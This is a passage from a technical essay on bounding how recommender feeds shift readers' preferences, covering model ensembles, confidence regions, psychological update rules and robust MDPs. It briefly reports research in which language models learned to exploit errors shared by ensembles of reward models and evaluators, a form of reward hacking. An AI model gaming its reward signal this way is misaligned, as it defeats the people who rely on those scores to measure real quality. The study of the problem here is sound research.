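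| Source of error | Example in a user model | Shrinks with more of the same logs? | What makes members differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | The choice model can't represent how readers choose | No | Different choice models and architectures |
| Estimation bias | Regularisation smooths away rare, abrupt changes of taste | Partly | Different regularisation |
| Data uncertainty | The logs happen to contain few converted readers | Yes | Resampled logs |
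| Procedural uncertainty | Two training runs end in different models | Not entirely | Different random seeds |
| Distributional uncertainty | A new feed produces histories unlike any in the logs | No | Logs from other policies |

Many ensembles vary only the randomness in training, so they capture only procedural uncertainty. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that this is usually the larger part of the uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge, which would explain why such ensembles work well. Jiménez and colleagues show a case where they don't, using a synthetic curve that was hard to learn in one region even though the data there had almost no noise. Regularisation kept the models from following the curve. The models still disagreed little, and the misfit raised the ensemble's estimate of the noise in the data. An ensemble of user models could fail in the same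 way if it fitted a few readers' conversions as erratic clicking.

Let $D$ be a policy's true shift, and let member $k$'s estimate be $D_k=D+c+u_k$, where $c$ is the error that all members share and $u_k$ is the member's own. Disagreement between members depends only on the $u_k$. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use this decomposition for groups of language-model judges that score responses. They prove that the shared error cannot be determined from the members' scores alone, because adding any amount to the true value and subtracting it from every member's error leaves the scores unchanged.

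The worst-case penalty uses

$$\max_k D_k = D+c+\max_k u_k,$$

so it covers the true shift only if some member's own error is large enough to offset a shared understatement. Carroll and colleagues' learned model put the unpenalised policy's shift at 5.01 instead of 8.23. Suppose ten models shared that error and their estimates varied around 5.01 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The largest estimate would average about 5.8, and with a hundred models it would average about 6.3. Averaging the members would gain even less. Afrin and Shihab give the effective number of independent members as $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$, where $J$ is the number of members and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.5, ten members are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 1.98.

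Errors shared by all the models in an ensemble do more damage when designers optimise against it, because the search favours policies whose shift every member understates. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied the same problem with reward models, which predict how people would rate a language model's responses. Ensembles beat single reward models, and did better when their members were pretrained with different random seeds than when only the fine-tuning seeds differed. Language models still learned to exploit errors that all the members shared. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of evaluators gave a smoother training signal than a single one, but in long runs the group's score kept rising while accuracy on mathematics problems fell. For a user model, these results favour varying the logs, the choice model and the kind of network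 over repeating one training run with new seeds.

### Language models as simulated users

Designers could also seek variety by having language models from different companies play the users, but this may not add much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed.

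In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. A worst-case penalty is more likely than a vote to benefit when only one model is correct, because it needs only one model to predict a large enough shift. However, a single model that greatly overestimates the shift also sets the penalty.

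In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested 24 simulated users, most of them general-purpose language models, on conversations in which people ask an AI assistant for help with coding or writing. They sorted descriptions of the users' behaviour into 500 clusters and compared how real and simulated users were spread across them, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. On coding, two samples of real users differed by 0.028, while the closest simulator, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from real users by 0.246. Thirty percent of the pairwise comparisons between simulators were below 0.10. Having Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 each play some of the users reduced the gap to 0.226, but a pair of similar simulators did worse than the better of the two alone.

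*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks that users carry out with an AI agent. The simulators tended to share the same faults. Their simulated users were too cooperative, too alike in style and seldom frustrated, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

Changing a simulator's prompt can also alter results. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), telling the simulated users to use fewer polite phrases moved 11 of 18 tasks into a different difficulty band. The simulated users then matched Indian and Kenyan participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English better, but matched Nigerian participants and speakers of Standard American English worse. A simulator's calibration can therefore differ between groups. The choice of language model also matters. *SimRec* (2026) is a system that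 learns to search, ask questions and recommend from simulated conversations. One replacement for the language model that played the user lowered the accuracy of the system's top result by 1.66 percentage points, and another raised it.

These comparisons all cover how simulated users behave in a conversation, not whether their preferences change as real people's do. An overly agreeable simulator might overstate a feed's influence, and one whose users are too similar might leave out the readers whom the feed changes most.

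### Confidence regions from counts

The second construction estimates transition probabilities from counts. Suppose designers sort readers into $S$ preference states and the platform has $A$ feeds. For each pair of state and feed, they count how often readers moved to each state the next day and divide by the number of observations $n$ for that pair to get estimated probabilities $\hat p$. An L1 ball around $\hat p$ contains every distribution $p$ with $\|p-\hat p\|_1\le\psi$, where the L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The radius $\psi$ should be just large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution with high confidence.

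To derive it, take any group $B$ of next states. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives a chance of at most $e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}$ that the observed frequency of $B$ exceeds its true probability by $\epsilon/2$ or more. The L1 distance is twice the largest such excess over all groups. There are $2^S$ groups, but the empty group and the group of all states can never have an excess, which leaves $2^S-2$. Adding up the chances gives

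$$\Pr\big(\|\hat p-p\|_1\ge\epsilon\big)\le(2^S-2)\,e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}.$$

All $S\cdot A$ estimates should hold at once with probability at least $1-\delta$, so each may fail with probability at most $\delta/(SA)$. Setting the right-hand side equal to that and solving for $\epsilon$ gives the radius:

$$\psi=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{S\,A\,(2^S-2)}{\delta}}.$$

Petrik and colleagues use the same formula with $2^S$ instead of $2^S-2$, which makes the radius slightly larger. For three preference states, three feeds and $\delta=0.05$, the fraction is $3\times3\times6/0.05=1080$, and its logarithm is 6.98. With 100 observations for each state and feed, the radius is $\sqrt{0.02\times6.98}$, or about 0.37. The radius is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so with 10,000 observations for each it is about 0.037. The radius grows with the number of states, as the table shows for three feeds.

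| Preference states | $n=100$ | $n=1{,}000$ | $n=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.052 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.40 | 0.125 |

The L1 distance between two distributions is at most 2, so a radius of 1.25 excludes little. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, note that total data must grow roughly with the square of the number of states to keep the same precision.

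A radius of 0.37 lets any single probability be wrong by up to about 0.19, because probability added to one state must be taken from others, so the error counts twice toward the radius. If 12 of 100 readers came to prefer sensational news under the balanced feed B, the region allows any chance of that change from 0 to 31 percent. The margins for B and the unranked feed W are independent, so one model in the region can raise B's chance while lowering W's. This removes much of the benefit of the coupled comparison when the two policies serve different feeds. Suppose the estimates are 0.10 for W and 0.12 for B, as under $m_1$ in the earlier example. With 100 observations of each feed, B's worst-case shift is 0.31 instead of the 0.02 difference between the estimates, and the penalty makes W the best choice. B becomes the best choice again once each feed has about 1,400 observations.

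**Likelihood regions.** Designers can instead keep every distribution under which the logged counts are almost as probable as under the best estimate. Replacing $\hat p$ by $p$ lowers the log-likelihood by $n\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)$, so the region is a ball in Kullback-Leibler divergence whose radius shrinks as $1/n$. With three states and three feeds, the usual large-sample threshold gives a radius of 0.052 at $n=100$. Every distribution in that ball lies within an L1 distance of 0.32 of the estimate, compared with 0.37 for the L1 ball. However, Petrik and Russell warn that likelihood regions have no finite-sample guarantees.

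The order of the two distributions in the divergence also matters. The likelihood region includes models that give positive probability to a transition that never appears in the logs, but a ball defined by $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)$ excludes them. If the logs contained no conversions, every model in that ball would assign conversion zero probability.

The count-based formula also assumes independent observations, but a platform has long histories of the same people. *A Short Survey on Probabilistic Reinforcement Learning* (Russel, 2019) describes a method by Wiesemann that builds the region from one recorded sequence of states and actions. The region still contains the true transitions with a chosen probability.

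**Wasserstein balls.** L1 distance and Kullback-Leibler divergence don't account for how far apart two preference states are, so a change from mild to moderate interest counts the same as one from mild interest to obsession. Wasserstein distance is the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting longer moves more heavily. It suits preferences that lie on a scale, or on a circle like the one in Carroll and colleagues' simulation.

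*Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026) trained a network to set the radius of such a ball according to circumstances, aiming at the 90th percentile of the forecast error. In a test on 20 US stocks, the average radius was 24 and the annual return was 26.3 percent, compared with 35 and 27.5 percent for a fixed radius chosen on validation data. The ball covered the actual outcome only about 76 percent of the time. When Guo removed the calibration step, the radius collapsed and the portfolio lost money. A news app can't copy that step directly because it never learns the reader's actual preferences, whereas an investor soon learns the actual return. The app could calibrate the radius only on clicks.

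**Bayesian credible regions.** Petrik and Russell also build regions from a prior, a distribution expressing what the designers believed before seeing the logs. They update the prior with the counts, draw many transition distributions from the posterior, and centre the ball on the mean. The radius is the smallest that leaves at most a fraction $\delta/(SA)$ of the draws outside.

Their example has three states, one action and ten observed transitions, split 3, 2 and 5, with a uniform prior. At 90 percent confidence, a calculation from those numbers gives a radius of about 0.6, while their version of the Hoeffding formula gives 1.05. But the smaller region depends on the prior. Informative priors shrink it further, but one that assigns conversions a low probability can exclude the models designers most need to guard against.

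Petrik and Russell argue that both kinds of region are larger than necessary, because they hold for every policy at once when designers need a guarantee only for the policy they deploy. Their algorithm starts with a small set, solves the robust problem, and checks whether the set is large enough for the solution. If it isn't, the algorithm enlarges the set and repeats. This guarantees a lower bound on a policy's return, but the method would need adapting to bound the difference between two policies.

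### What choice logs can't settle

Building any of the regions above requires counts of how often readers moved between preference states, but a platform can count only choices, so the region depends on the choice model. Suppose a reader sees slates that are half sensational news and half other news, and the share of her clicks that go to sensational items rises from 60 to 80 percent. Under Carroll and colleagues' choice model, the odds of her choosing one type over the other depend on the predictability parameter $\beta_c$ times the gap between how well the two types suit her. If $\beta_c$ stayed at 1, that gap grew from 0.41 to 1.39, a large change of taste. If her tastes stayed the same, $\beta_c$ rose from 1 to about 3.4, and she only became more consistent in choosing what she already liked. More click data would make the 80 percent estimate more precise but would not favour either explanation.

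Carroll and colleagues tested their network with one mis-specified choice model and found that it still predicted preferences almost as well as an exact calculation with the true dynamics. A worse choice model also fitted held-out choices less well, so designers can use that fit to reject bad choice models. This check can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same clicks, such as the two for this reader.

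More data can even make the region exclude the truth. Suppose readers' tastes never change, half of the readers are in each of two preference states, and a model assigns each reader to the wrong state 10 percent of the time, independently each day. About 18 percent of readers would seem to change state from one day to the next, and the estimated distribution would be about 0.36 from the truth in L1 distance. With the three-state radii, a ball built from 100 observations would just contain the truth on average, and one built from 10,000 would exclude it.

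If the platform has never served a feed, $n$ is zero and the region contains every possible transition. An ensemble tends to have the opposite problem. Its set of models can be too small, because its members can extrapolate alike and all be wrong. Carroll and colleagues hope that real platforms have logs from many diverse policies. Even then, if a ranking system gives sensational slates to readers who are already drifting toward sensational news, the drift will look like an effect of the slates in the counts. Petrik and Russell accept logs from any policy, but they assume that the next state follows the true transition probabilities for the recorded state and action. That assumption fails when the ranking system uses information that the recorded state leaves out. Assigning feeds at random to a small share of readers solves this for the feeds in the experiment.

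Pooling data from all readers can produce a region that excludes the susceptible ones. In the earlier mix with 5 percent susceptible readers, the chance of coming to prefer sensational news under feed S is 0.40 for them and 0.10 for the rest, or 0.115 when pooled. With 10,000 observations, the region would allow a pooled chance of at most about 0.13, so no model in it would describe the susceptible readers. Counting the two groups separately would include them, but only 500 of the observations come from susceptible readers, so the radius for their estimates would be about 0.18. Designers would also have to identify the susceptible readers, and the logs may not contain what distinguishes them.

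### Separating the two kinds of error

Designers can estimate how much of the error more data would remove by retraining the models on a quarter, half and all of the logs. If the estimated shifts from different resamples move closer together as the data grow, small samples caused some of the error. If models with different choice assumptions settle on different shifts, more of the same logs won't resolve the difference. Neither comparison can reveal an error that all the models share, so detecting one requires outside evidence, such as a survey of readers' tastes.

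Afrin and Shihab show that random error in a single outside measure looks exactly like an error shared by every member of the ensemble. They correct for this by using two outside measures with independent errors. For a news app, these could be survey answers and choices from an unranked page. The correction fails if both measures overstate readers' tastes in the same way.

The set can represent the two kinds of error separately. For each choice model $c$ that fits the held-out clicks, designers compute an estimate $\hat p_c$ and combine the resulting balls:

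$$\mathcal U=\bigcup_{c}\big\{p:\|p-\hat p_c\|_1\le\psi\big\}.$$

More data shrinks each ball but does not bring the centres together. For the reader whose share of clicks on sensational content rose to 80 percent, one ball would centre on a large change of taste and another on no change, and the worst case would still be the large change however many clicks the app recorded. The designers have to supply the list of choice models themselves, and logged data cannot show that the list is complete.

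## Building the set from theories of preference change

Designers can also build the set from theory. An expert lists the mechanisms by which exposure might change what people like and writes each one as an update rule, a formula that gives tomorrow's preferences from today's preferences and what the system showed. The expert then bounds each rule's parameters. If $\Theta_k$ holds the allowed parameter values for rule $k$, the ambiguity set is

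$$\mathcal U=\bigcup_k\big\{m_k(\theta):\theta\in\Theta_k\big\}.$$

Carroll and colleagues consider their learned model an improvement on hand-written dynamics because it assumes less about the user. But a learned model can be badly wrong on feeds the platform has rarely served, where a theory at least gives a definite prediction. Hand-written rules can come from psychology or from opinion dynamics, the study of how people's views change as they interact.

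### Five update rules

In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) turned three well-known psychological effects into rules for how preferences change. In the rules below, $u_t$ is again the user's preference vector, $v_t$ is the item she sees, and $r_t=u_t^{\top}v_t$ is her liking for it.

Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. In a classic case from 1968, a person attended a university course covered in a black bag, and the other students were hostile at first but later became friendly. As a rule,

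$$u_{t+1}=u_t+\gamma(v_t-u_t),$$

so the user moves a fraction $\gamma$ of the way toward whatever she sees, whether or not she likes it.

Operant conditioning is the tendency to repeat behaviour that brings good results. Curmei and colleagues compare each rating with what the user has come to expect, a discounted average $\bar r_t$ of her past ratings:

$$u_{t+1}=u_t+\gamma|s_t|\big(\mathrm{sgn}(s_t)\,v_t-u_t\big),\qquad s_t=\arctan(r_t-\bar r_t).$$

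A pleasant surprise moves her toward the item and a disappointment moves her away from it. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts in the other order, which would make disappointing items more attractive. The version here follows the paper's description in words.)

Hedonic adaptation is the return of happiness to a baseline after good or bad events. With $\bar u$ as the baseline taste, the rule is

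$$u_{t+1}=u_t+\gamma(\bar u-u_t).$$

The item does not appear in this rule, so the user drifts back at the same speed under every feed. Curmei and colleagues prove that a user's preferences stay bounded under any mixture of these three rules, whatever the system recommends, provided the three values of $\gamma$ sum to at most 1.

Biased assimilation means accepting content one already agrees with and rejecting the rest. Dean and Morgenstern study it in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, using the update

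$$\tilde u_{t+1}=u_t+\eta\,(u_t^{\top}v_t)\,v_t$$

and then rescaling the result to length one. If she likes the item, the product in brackets is positive and she moves toward it. If she dislikes it, the product is negative and she moves away.

The fifth rule comes from economics. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, describe people who choose the worldview by which they judge their own experiences. In the simplest version, a person with worldview $w_t$ picks her next worldview $w'$ and an action $x'$ to maximise

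$$(1-\lambda_w)\,U(w',x')+\lambda_w\,U(w_t,x'),$$

where $U(w,x)$ is her enjoyment of action $x$ under worldview $w$, and $x'$ must be the best action under $w'$. The weight $\lambda_w$ measures her attachment to her present outlook. Suppose a reader with ordinary tastes gets 0.6 from ordinary news and −0.2 from sensational news, while a reader with sensational tastes gets 1.0 from sensational news. Keeping her ordinary tastes is worth 0.6 and switching is worth $1-1.2\lambda_w$, so she switches if $\lambda_w$ is below one third. If the app stops offering ordinary news, keeping her tastes is worth −0.2, and she switches at any $\lambda_w$ below 1. This is the theory behind Carroll and colleagues' simulated users.

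### One feed, five predictions

Suppose an app shows a reader the same sensational item every day. Her liking for it, on a scale from −1 to 1, starts at −0.2, a mild dislike. A second reader starts at 0.2. The table gives their liking after 10 and 30 days, using $\gamma=0.1$ and $\eta=0.1$, a discount of 0.9 on past ratings, and no random noise. In the operant model, each reader begins with an expectation of zero. In the hedonic model, her baseline is her starting taste. In the model where she chooses her preferences, the app offers her nothing else.

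| Rule | Starts at −0.2: day 10 | Day 30 | Starts at 0.2: day 10 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Operant conditioning | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Hedonic adaptation | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Biased assimilation | −0.47 | −0.96 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Chosen preferences | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The mere-exposure figures come from $1-(1-\gamma)^t(1-r_0)$. The biased-assimilation figures come from a closed form in Dean and Morgenstern's paper,

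$$r_t^{-2}-1=(1+\eta)^{-2t}\,(r_0^{-2}-1),$$

with the sign of $r_0$ preserved. (Their proposition prints the exponent as $-t$, but their proof gives $-2t$.)

After a month, the reader who began with a mild dislike of sensational news is devoted to it under mere exposure and detests it under biased assimilation. For the reader who began with a mild liking, the two rules nearly agree. The worst case depends on which rules the designers include in the set. Neither rule would have changed the first reader's taste if she had stayed off the app, so her shift is 1.15 under mere exposure and −0.76 under biased assimilation. If the penalty counts only movement toward sensational news, her penalty is zero when the set contains only biased assimilation, and adding mere exposure raises it to 1.15. If movement in either direction counts, adding mere exposure raises the penalty from 0.76 to 1.15. Carroll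 and colleagues' distance $D$ is signed, so under biased assimilation it would be negative for her, and subtracting it would offset part of the engagement the feed lost by alienating her.

Operant conditioning looks harmless in the table only because the run has no noise. When Curmei and colleagues add noise, their simulated user swings back and forth under a recommender that always shows the top-scoring item. Pleasant surprises raise her liking until her expectations catch up. Then one slightly disappointing item makes her ratings fall faster than her expectations, and she loses all interest until another item surprises her. Curmei and colleagues found no report of such swings in the psychology literature, so they think it especially important to test this rule on a real platform. Under the chosen-preferences rule, Bernheim and colleagues prove that the simple decision-maker described above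 cannot cycle between worldviews.

The reference course also depends on the rule. Under mere exposure, a random recommender leaves users scattered around a neutral point. Dean and Morgenstern cite a proof that, under biased assimilation, showing everyone the same randomly chosen items eventually splits a population into two opposed camps. A designer who uses random slates as the reference would count that polarisation as natural and would not penalise a feed that caused the same polarisation.

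### When the penalty ignores the dynamics

Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, examined a recommender that has a penalty for harm but treats tastes as fixed. It never lists harmful items, but users can ignore its slate and choose from the whole catalogue, which includes harmful ones. Similarly, a news app may never link to hoax sites, but a reader who finds nothing she likes in the app may go to one on her own.

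Let $p$ be the chance that she clicks on the slate, and let $\kappa$ be the chance that she picks something harmful if she doesn't. The objective with penalty weight $\lambda$ is

$$p-\lambda(1-p)\kappa=(1+\lambda\kappa)\,p-\lambda\kappa.$$

If the user's tastes never change, $\kappa$ is a constant, so the policy with the most clicks maximises the objective for every $\lambda\ge0$, and raising the penalty does not change the recommendations. Chee and colleagues prove that this policy is the usual one, which shows the $k$ highest-scoring items.

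When tastes change, $\kappa$ depends on the policy. Chee and colleagues assume that each user's tastes move toward the items she chooses, including harmful ones, and are also pulled back toward an inherent taste. Their formula mixes mere exposure and hedonic adaptation, except that only chosen items have an effect. Under this formula, the obvious algorithm is to find the best slate for current tastes, let the tastes settle, and repeat, but this can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy. Each round solves the fixed-taste problem, so the penalty weight never affects the result. A platform that regularly retrains its ranker on users' latest clicks does something similar.

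They then used gradients to optimise the slate and the settled tastes together. They tested the method on film ratings from MovieLens, with 100 users and 100 films in each of five genres, and counted a film as harmful if IMDb rated it "severe" in any parental-guidance category. In science fiction, the gradient method got clicks 81 percent of the time and led to harmful choices 3.7 percent of the time, compared with 75 and 5.4 percent for the policy that assumed fixed tastes. In fantasy films, the repeated-rounds algorithm did almost as well as the gradient method. The test scored all the policies under the same dynamics that the gradient method had optimised for, so it measures the benefit of having the right model but not the loss from having a wrong one. Chee and colleagues leave other dynamics open, including biased assimilation.

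A preference-shift penalty is zero for every policy if tastes never change. Adding a static model to the set therefore can't raise the worst case, but a set with only static models gives no protection against manipulation.

Diversity targets can't replace a model of the dynamics either. Curmei and colleagues designed a recommender that shows only items lying in the direction in which the user's estimated tastes have just moved. It did worse than a standard recommender for simulated users with fixed tastes, but for those who follow the mere-exposure rule, it achieved both more engagement and more varied consumption because it kept changing their tastes.

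### Where the parameter bounds come from

Laboratory experiments give some idea of the size of $\gamma$ for mere exposure. Curmei and colleagues cite a study in which people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products with different proportions. Each extra exposure raised their rating of a product's attractiveness by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale, or by 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. The middle of the scale is 3 points from the top, so these effects correspond to $\gamma$ of about 0.067 and 0.01 there. If one day of the feed counts as one exposure, the reader who starts at −0.2 ends the month between 0.11 and 0.85. The table's $\gamma$ of 0.1, which Curmei and colleagues also use in their simulations, is higher than both estimates.

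These are average effects, and Curmei and colleagues quote them without confidence intervals. A bound should come from the upper end of an interval, preferably one estimated for the people who react most. The experiment measured the appeal of a product's shape, and a taste for a kind of news may behave differently.

Hedonic adaptation is harder to bound, because the measured speeds vary so much. In one study, people's happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale over three days. In another, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between 10 seconds and one minute into the song. The second decline was more than ten thousand times faster per unit of time, so the designers have to decide whether the rule runs per day, per item or per second. The song study also seems to measure boredom with one item, and the rule has no term for individual items. A designer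 might reasonably add a sixth rule in which repetition lowers liking.

These papers give no usable numbers for the other rules. Most evidence for operant conditioning comes from animals, and the closest work on consumers varied things like shipping costs in a simulated online shop. Curmei and colleagues point out that applying operant conditioning to preferences means assuming that changes in behaviour reflect changes in taste. Dean and Morgenstern take their update from mathematical work on polarisation and treat $\eta$ as a free parameter.

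An experiment on the platform would give better bounds. As an invented example, suppose an app assigns readers whose liking starts at −0.2 to either a month of daily sensational items or a month off the app, then surveys both groups. If the 95 percent interval for the difference in liking runs from 0.02 to 0.10, then under mere exposure $\gamma$ lies between about 0.0006 and 0.003. The upper end is less than a twentieth of the larger laboratory value, and the worst case shrinks accordingly.

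The experimenters should report results separately by initial attitude. If readers follow biased assimilation and half start at −0.2 and half at 0.2, a month of the sensational item moves each reader by 0.76, but the two groups move in opposite directions and the average change is zero. A platform that looked only at the average would conclude that its feed had no effect.

### Who chooses the rules

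The choice of rules can decide the penalty before anyone looks at data. A set containing only hedonic adaptation gives every feed a penalty of zero, since users drift the same way under the feed and under the reference. A platform could choose that set to make its feed look harmless and cite real psychology in support. The team responsible for engagement should therefore not make the choice alone. People from outside the company, including psychologists, could choose the rules and bounds before anyone calculates the resulting penalties, and publish their reasons for each inclusion and omission.

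Such a group could follow Curmei and colleagues' method. For each mechanism, it would state the effect and the evidence, write the rule, simulate it under several recommenders, and compare the predictions with data from a real system. Curmei and colleagues did not do the last step for their own rules. They use the method to criticise other models, including one that predicts interest in a topic growing without limit, which they consider implausible. They also object that Carroll and colleagues never discuss whether the theory of chosen preferences applies to recommenders.

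### How many rules to admit

The main argument for a broad set is that platform data may not distinguish the rules. A ranking system mostly shows people things they already like, and in that case mere exposure and biased assimilation make similar predictions. If $\eta$ in biased assimilation is 0.177 instead of 0.1, both rules predict that a reader who starts at 0.2 will reach 0.72 on day 10. Their predictions for day 5 are 0.53 and 0.42, a gap that a small error in the choice model could hide. For a reader who starts at −0.2, the rules predict 0.58 and −0.72 on day 10. Designers who keep only the rule that fits the logs slightly better are therefore guessing how readers respond to things they dislike.

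A broad set of rules is less of a drawback if some feed does well under all of them. Dean and Morgenstern show how to find one for biased assimilation. Always showing the item closest to a reader's taste pulls her taste onto that item, but a random mix of items can hold it nearly still. Suppose two items lie 30 degrees either side of her taste and the app shows each half the time. Under biased assimilation, her taste stays close to its original direction, provided she becomes less sensitive to recommendations over time. Under mere exposure, a short calculation shows that her average taste keeps its direction and weakens to about 0.87 of its original strength. Showing only one of the two items would move her taste all the way to it under either rule. A worst-case penalty over both rules would therefore favour the balanced mix. The method needs suitable items around her taste and a good estimate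 of that taste.

The reason to limit the set is that any implausible model in it can become the worst case. In the table, the chosen-preferences rule puts both readers at the top of the scale after one day, so if the set includes that rule, the other four do not affect the penalty for any feed that stops offering ordinary news. Theories also tend to predict larger changes than researchers observe. Curmei and colleagues cite audits in which real recommenders did not produce the extremism or polarisation that theoretical models imply. They suggest rejecting models in which users end up consuming a single kind of content with near certainty.

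That test makes sense for a typical user, but a preference-shift penalty is partly meant to protect the few readers who do become obsessed. Designers can apply the test to a simulated population instead of to each simulated reader. A model in which every reader becomes obsessed conflicts with the audits, but a model in which one reader in a hundred does may be realistic.

Some mechanisms have no evidence behind them, such as a rule under which a single slate changes someone's tastes permanently. If researchers have run a well-designed experiment and found that the effect is at most small, the designers can include the rule with that limit. If nobody has looked for the effect, the designers could leave the rule out of the training set but simulate the finished policy under it. If the policy does badly in that simulation, a small randomised trial would be a better guide than either including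 the rule or ignoring it.

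## Computing the worst case

Computing the worst-case penalty amounts to solving a game. The designers choose a policy, then an adversary who sees it picks, from the ambiguity set, the model of the reader under which the policy does worst. The adversary is a way of writing the maximum over models and doesn't represent anyone trying to make the reader suggestible. Designers solve the adversary's half of the game to compute the penalty for a given policy, and both halves to find the best policy.

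### A short list of models

When the set is a short list of whole models, such as an ensemble or a few psychological rules, designers can solve the adversary's half of the problem with the loop already described. They simulate both policies under each model and take the largest difference.

Simulation noise inflates that maximum, because a model can have the largest estimate by chance. Suppose ten models imply the same true shift, and designers estimate it for each model from 1,000 simulated readers per policy, about a tenth of whom change their tastes. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.013, so the largest of the ten will exceed the true shift by about 0.02 on average. An error of that size would double the estimate of feed B's shift in the earlier example. Simulating the worst model again with fresh readers removes the upward bias.

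Finding the best policy is harder, even with two models. Grand-Clément gives an example that translates easily to a news app. Every other day, the app chooses between two feeds. One leaves the reader's tastes alone, and the app scores a point the next day. The other turns her toward sensational news for a day, and the app scores nothing. Her tastes then recover. The two models disagree about which feed is which. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, the guaranteed returns are:

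| Policy | Worst-case return |
|---|---|
| Always the same feed | 0 |
| Flip a coin every time | 2.37 |
| Flip a coin once, then keep whichever feed did no harm | 4.29 |
| Know the true model in advance | 4.74 |

An ordinary MDP has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Here the best policy must also depend on the outcome of the first trial, which reveals which model is true. A search over policies that ignore history would stop at 2.37. The better policy experiments on the reader, which has little downside in this example only because her tastes recover overnight.

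The advantage disappears if designers add a third model in which each feed does harm half the time. Under that model the first trial reveals nothing, and no policy can guarantee more than 2.37.

In practice, designers would probably train the policy in small steps, each time finding the worst model for the current policy and adjusting the policy to do better under that model. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that this converges to the best policy that ignores history, for ambiguity sets of any shape. The number of steps grows as $1/\epsilon^4$, so halving the error $\epsilon$ takes 16 times as many steps. The proof assumes that the trainer can find the worst model at each step, which the loop does for a short list of models.

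### The robust Bellman equation

A confidence region contains infinitely many models, so designers can't check them one by one. If the set has the right shape, they can use dynamic programming, which solves an ordinary MDP by computing each state's value, the best return available from that state onward. This value depends only on the next reward and the values of the possible next states.

An ambiguity set is (s,a)-rectangular if the adversary can choose the transition probabilities separately for every pair of state and action. Formally, $\mathcal U=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal U_{sa}$, where $\mathcal U_{sa}$ contains the allowed distributions over next states after action $a$ in state $s$. The L1 confidence region is of this kind, because every pair of preference state and feed has its own ball. The values then satisfy the robust Bellman equation:

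$$v(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal U_{sa}}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

Iyengar published this approach in 2005, as did Nilim and El Ghaoui independently.

In an s-rectangular set, $\mathcal U=\prod_s\mathcal U_s$. The adversary still chooses separately for each state, but the choices for different actions in the same state can constrain each other. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem gave these sets their name in 2013. The policy may now have to randomise, so the equation maximises over the probabilities $\pi(s,a)$ of taking each action:

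$$v(s)=\max_{\pi(s)}\ \min_{P_s\in\mathcal U_s}\ \sum_a\pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

When the policy is fixed, the adversary's problem is itself an MDP. In each state, the adversary picks a distribution over next states, the reader moves to one of them, and the adversary picks again. The adversary's policy consists of one choice for each state, and dynamic programming finds the worst choice in each state given the values of the next states. Rectangularity guarantees that these choices together form a model in the set. Without rectangularity, the worst choices for different states may come from different models, in which case the recursion returns a worst case that no model in the set produces.

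Designers can solve the equation by starting from any guess for $v$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Cutting the error to a thousandth of its starting value takes at most 66 passes at $\gamma=0.9$ and 688 at $\gamma=0.99$.

Grand-Clément proves that if the set is also convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, the designers can guarantee as much by moving first as by moving second, and they lose nothing by ignoring history. For (s,a)-rectangular sets, the same holds without convexity, and the best policy need not randomise. The solution also includes a specific worst model. Designers can show its transition probabilities to a psychologist and ask whether any reader could behave that way.

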